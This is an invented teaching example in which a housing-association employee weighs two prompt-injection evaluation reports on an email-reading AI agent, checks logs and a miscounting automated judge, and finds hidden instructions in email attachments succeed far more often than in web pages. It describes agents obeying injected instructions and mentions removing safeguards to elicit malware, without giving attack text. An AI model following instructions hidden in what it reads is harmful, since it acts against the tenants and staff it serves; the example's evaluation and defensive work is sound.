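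The following example is invented. Amina works for a housing association that wants an AI agent called Heron to read tenants' emails and draft replies. She is worried about prompt injection and finds two reports:

- A government institute tried 300 unpublished attacks on a pre-release version, and six succeeded, or 2 per cent. It had access to the model's internals and concluded that Heron resists hidden instructions well.
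- An open project tried 500 published attacks on the released version through the public interface, and counted 90 successes, or 18 per cent. Anyone can read its logs.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95 per cent intervals are about 1 to 4 per cent for the institute and 15 to 22 per cent for the project. The reports differ in the model version, the attacks and possibly the scoring, so Amina starts with what she can check.

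She reads the logs of all 90 successes in about half a day. In 30 of them, Heron only mentioned the hidden instruction in its summary and didn't obey it. The project's automated judge had counted these by mistake. That leaves 60 real successes, or 12 per cent. (She also reads some of the runs that the judge marked as safe, in case it missed any successful attacks, and finds none.)

The logs also show where the attacks were hidden. Five of the 250 attacks in web pages succeeded (2 per cent), compared with 55 of the 250 in email attachments (22 per cent).

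Amina can't see the institute's attacks, but she can ask about them without learning anything dangerous. The institute tells her that it hid all 300 in web pages. The two reports therefore agree about web pages, and only the open project tested attachments. The institute's secret attacks are still useful because they suggest that the low rate for web pages isn't just the result of the developer training Heron on published attacks.

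The housing association's emails often have attachments, so the 22 per cent figure matters most. Amina replays some of the successful attacks on the current version, using invented tenants, and rewords a few in case the developer has blocked only the originals. Most still work, so she decides that Heron may read emails but not open attachments.

She would have made the same decision if the institute had refused to answer her question, because a low failure rate on attacks she can't see doesn't cancel a failure she can reproduce herself. But she would have been less sure about web pages.

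Deep access would matter more if the disagreement were about what Heron can do. If the institute removed the safeguards and found that Heron could write working malware, while the open project asked for malware 500 times and got only refusals, Amina would have good reason to believe the institute, especially if a second institute had checked its tasks. She would also want to know how easily an attacker could get around the safeguards, which neither report measured.

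She records the version and date beside each finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, so she will need to test the attachments again when the developer updates Heron.
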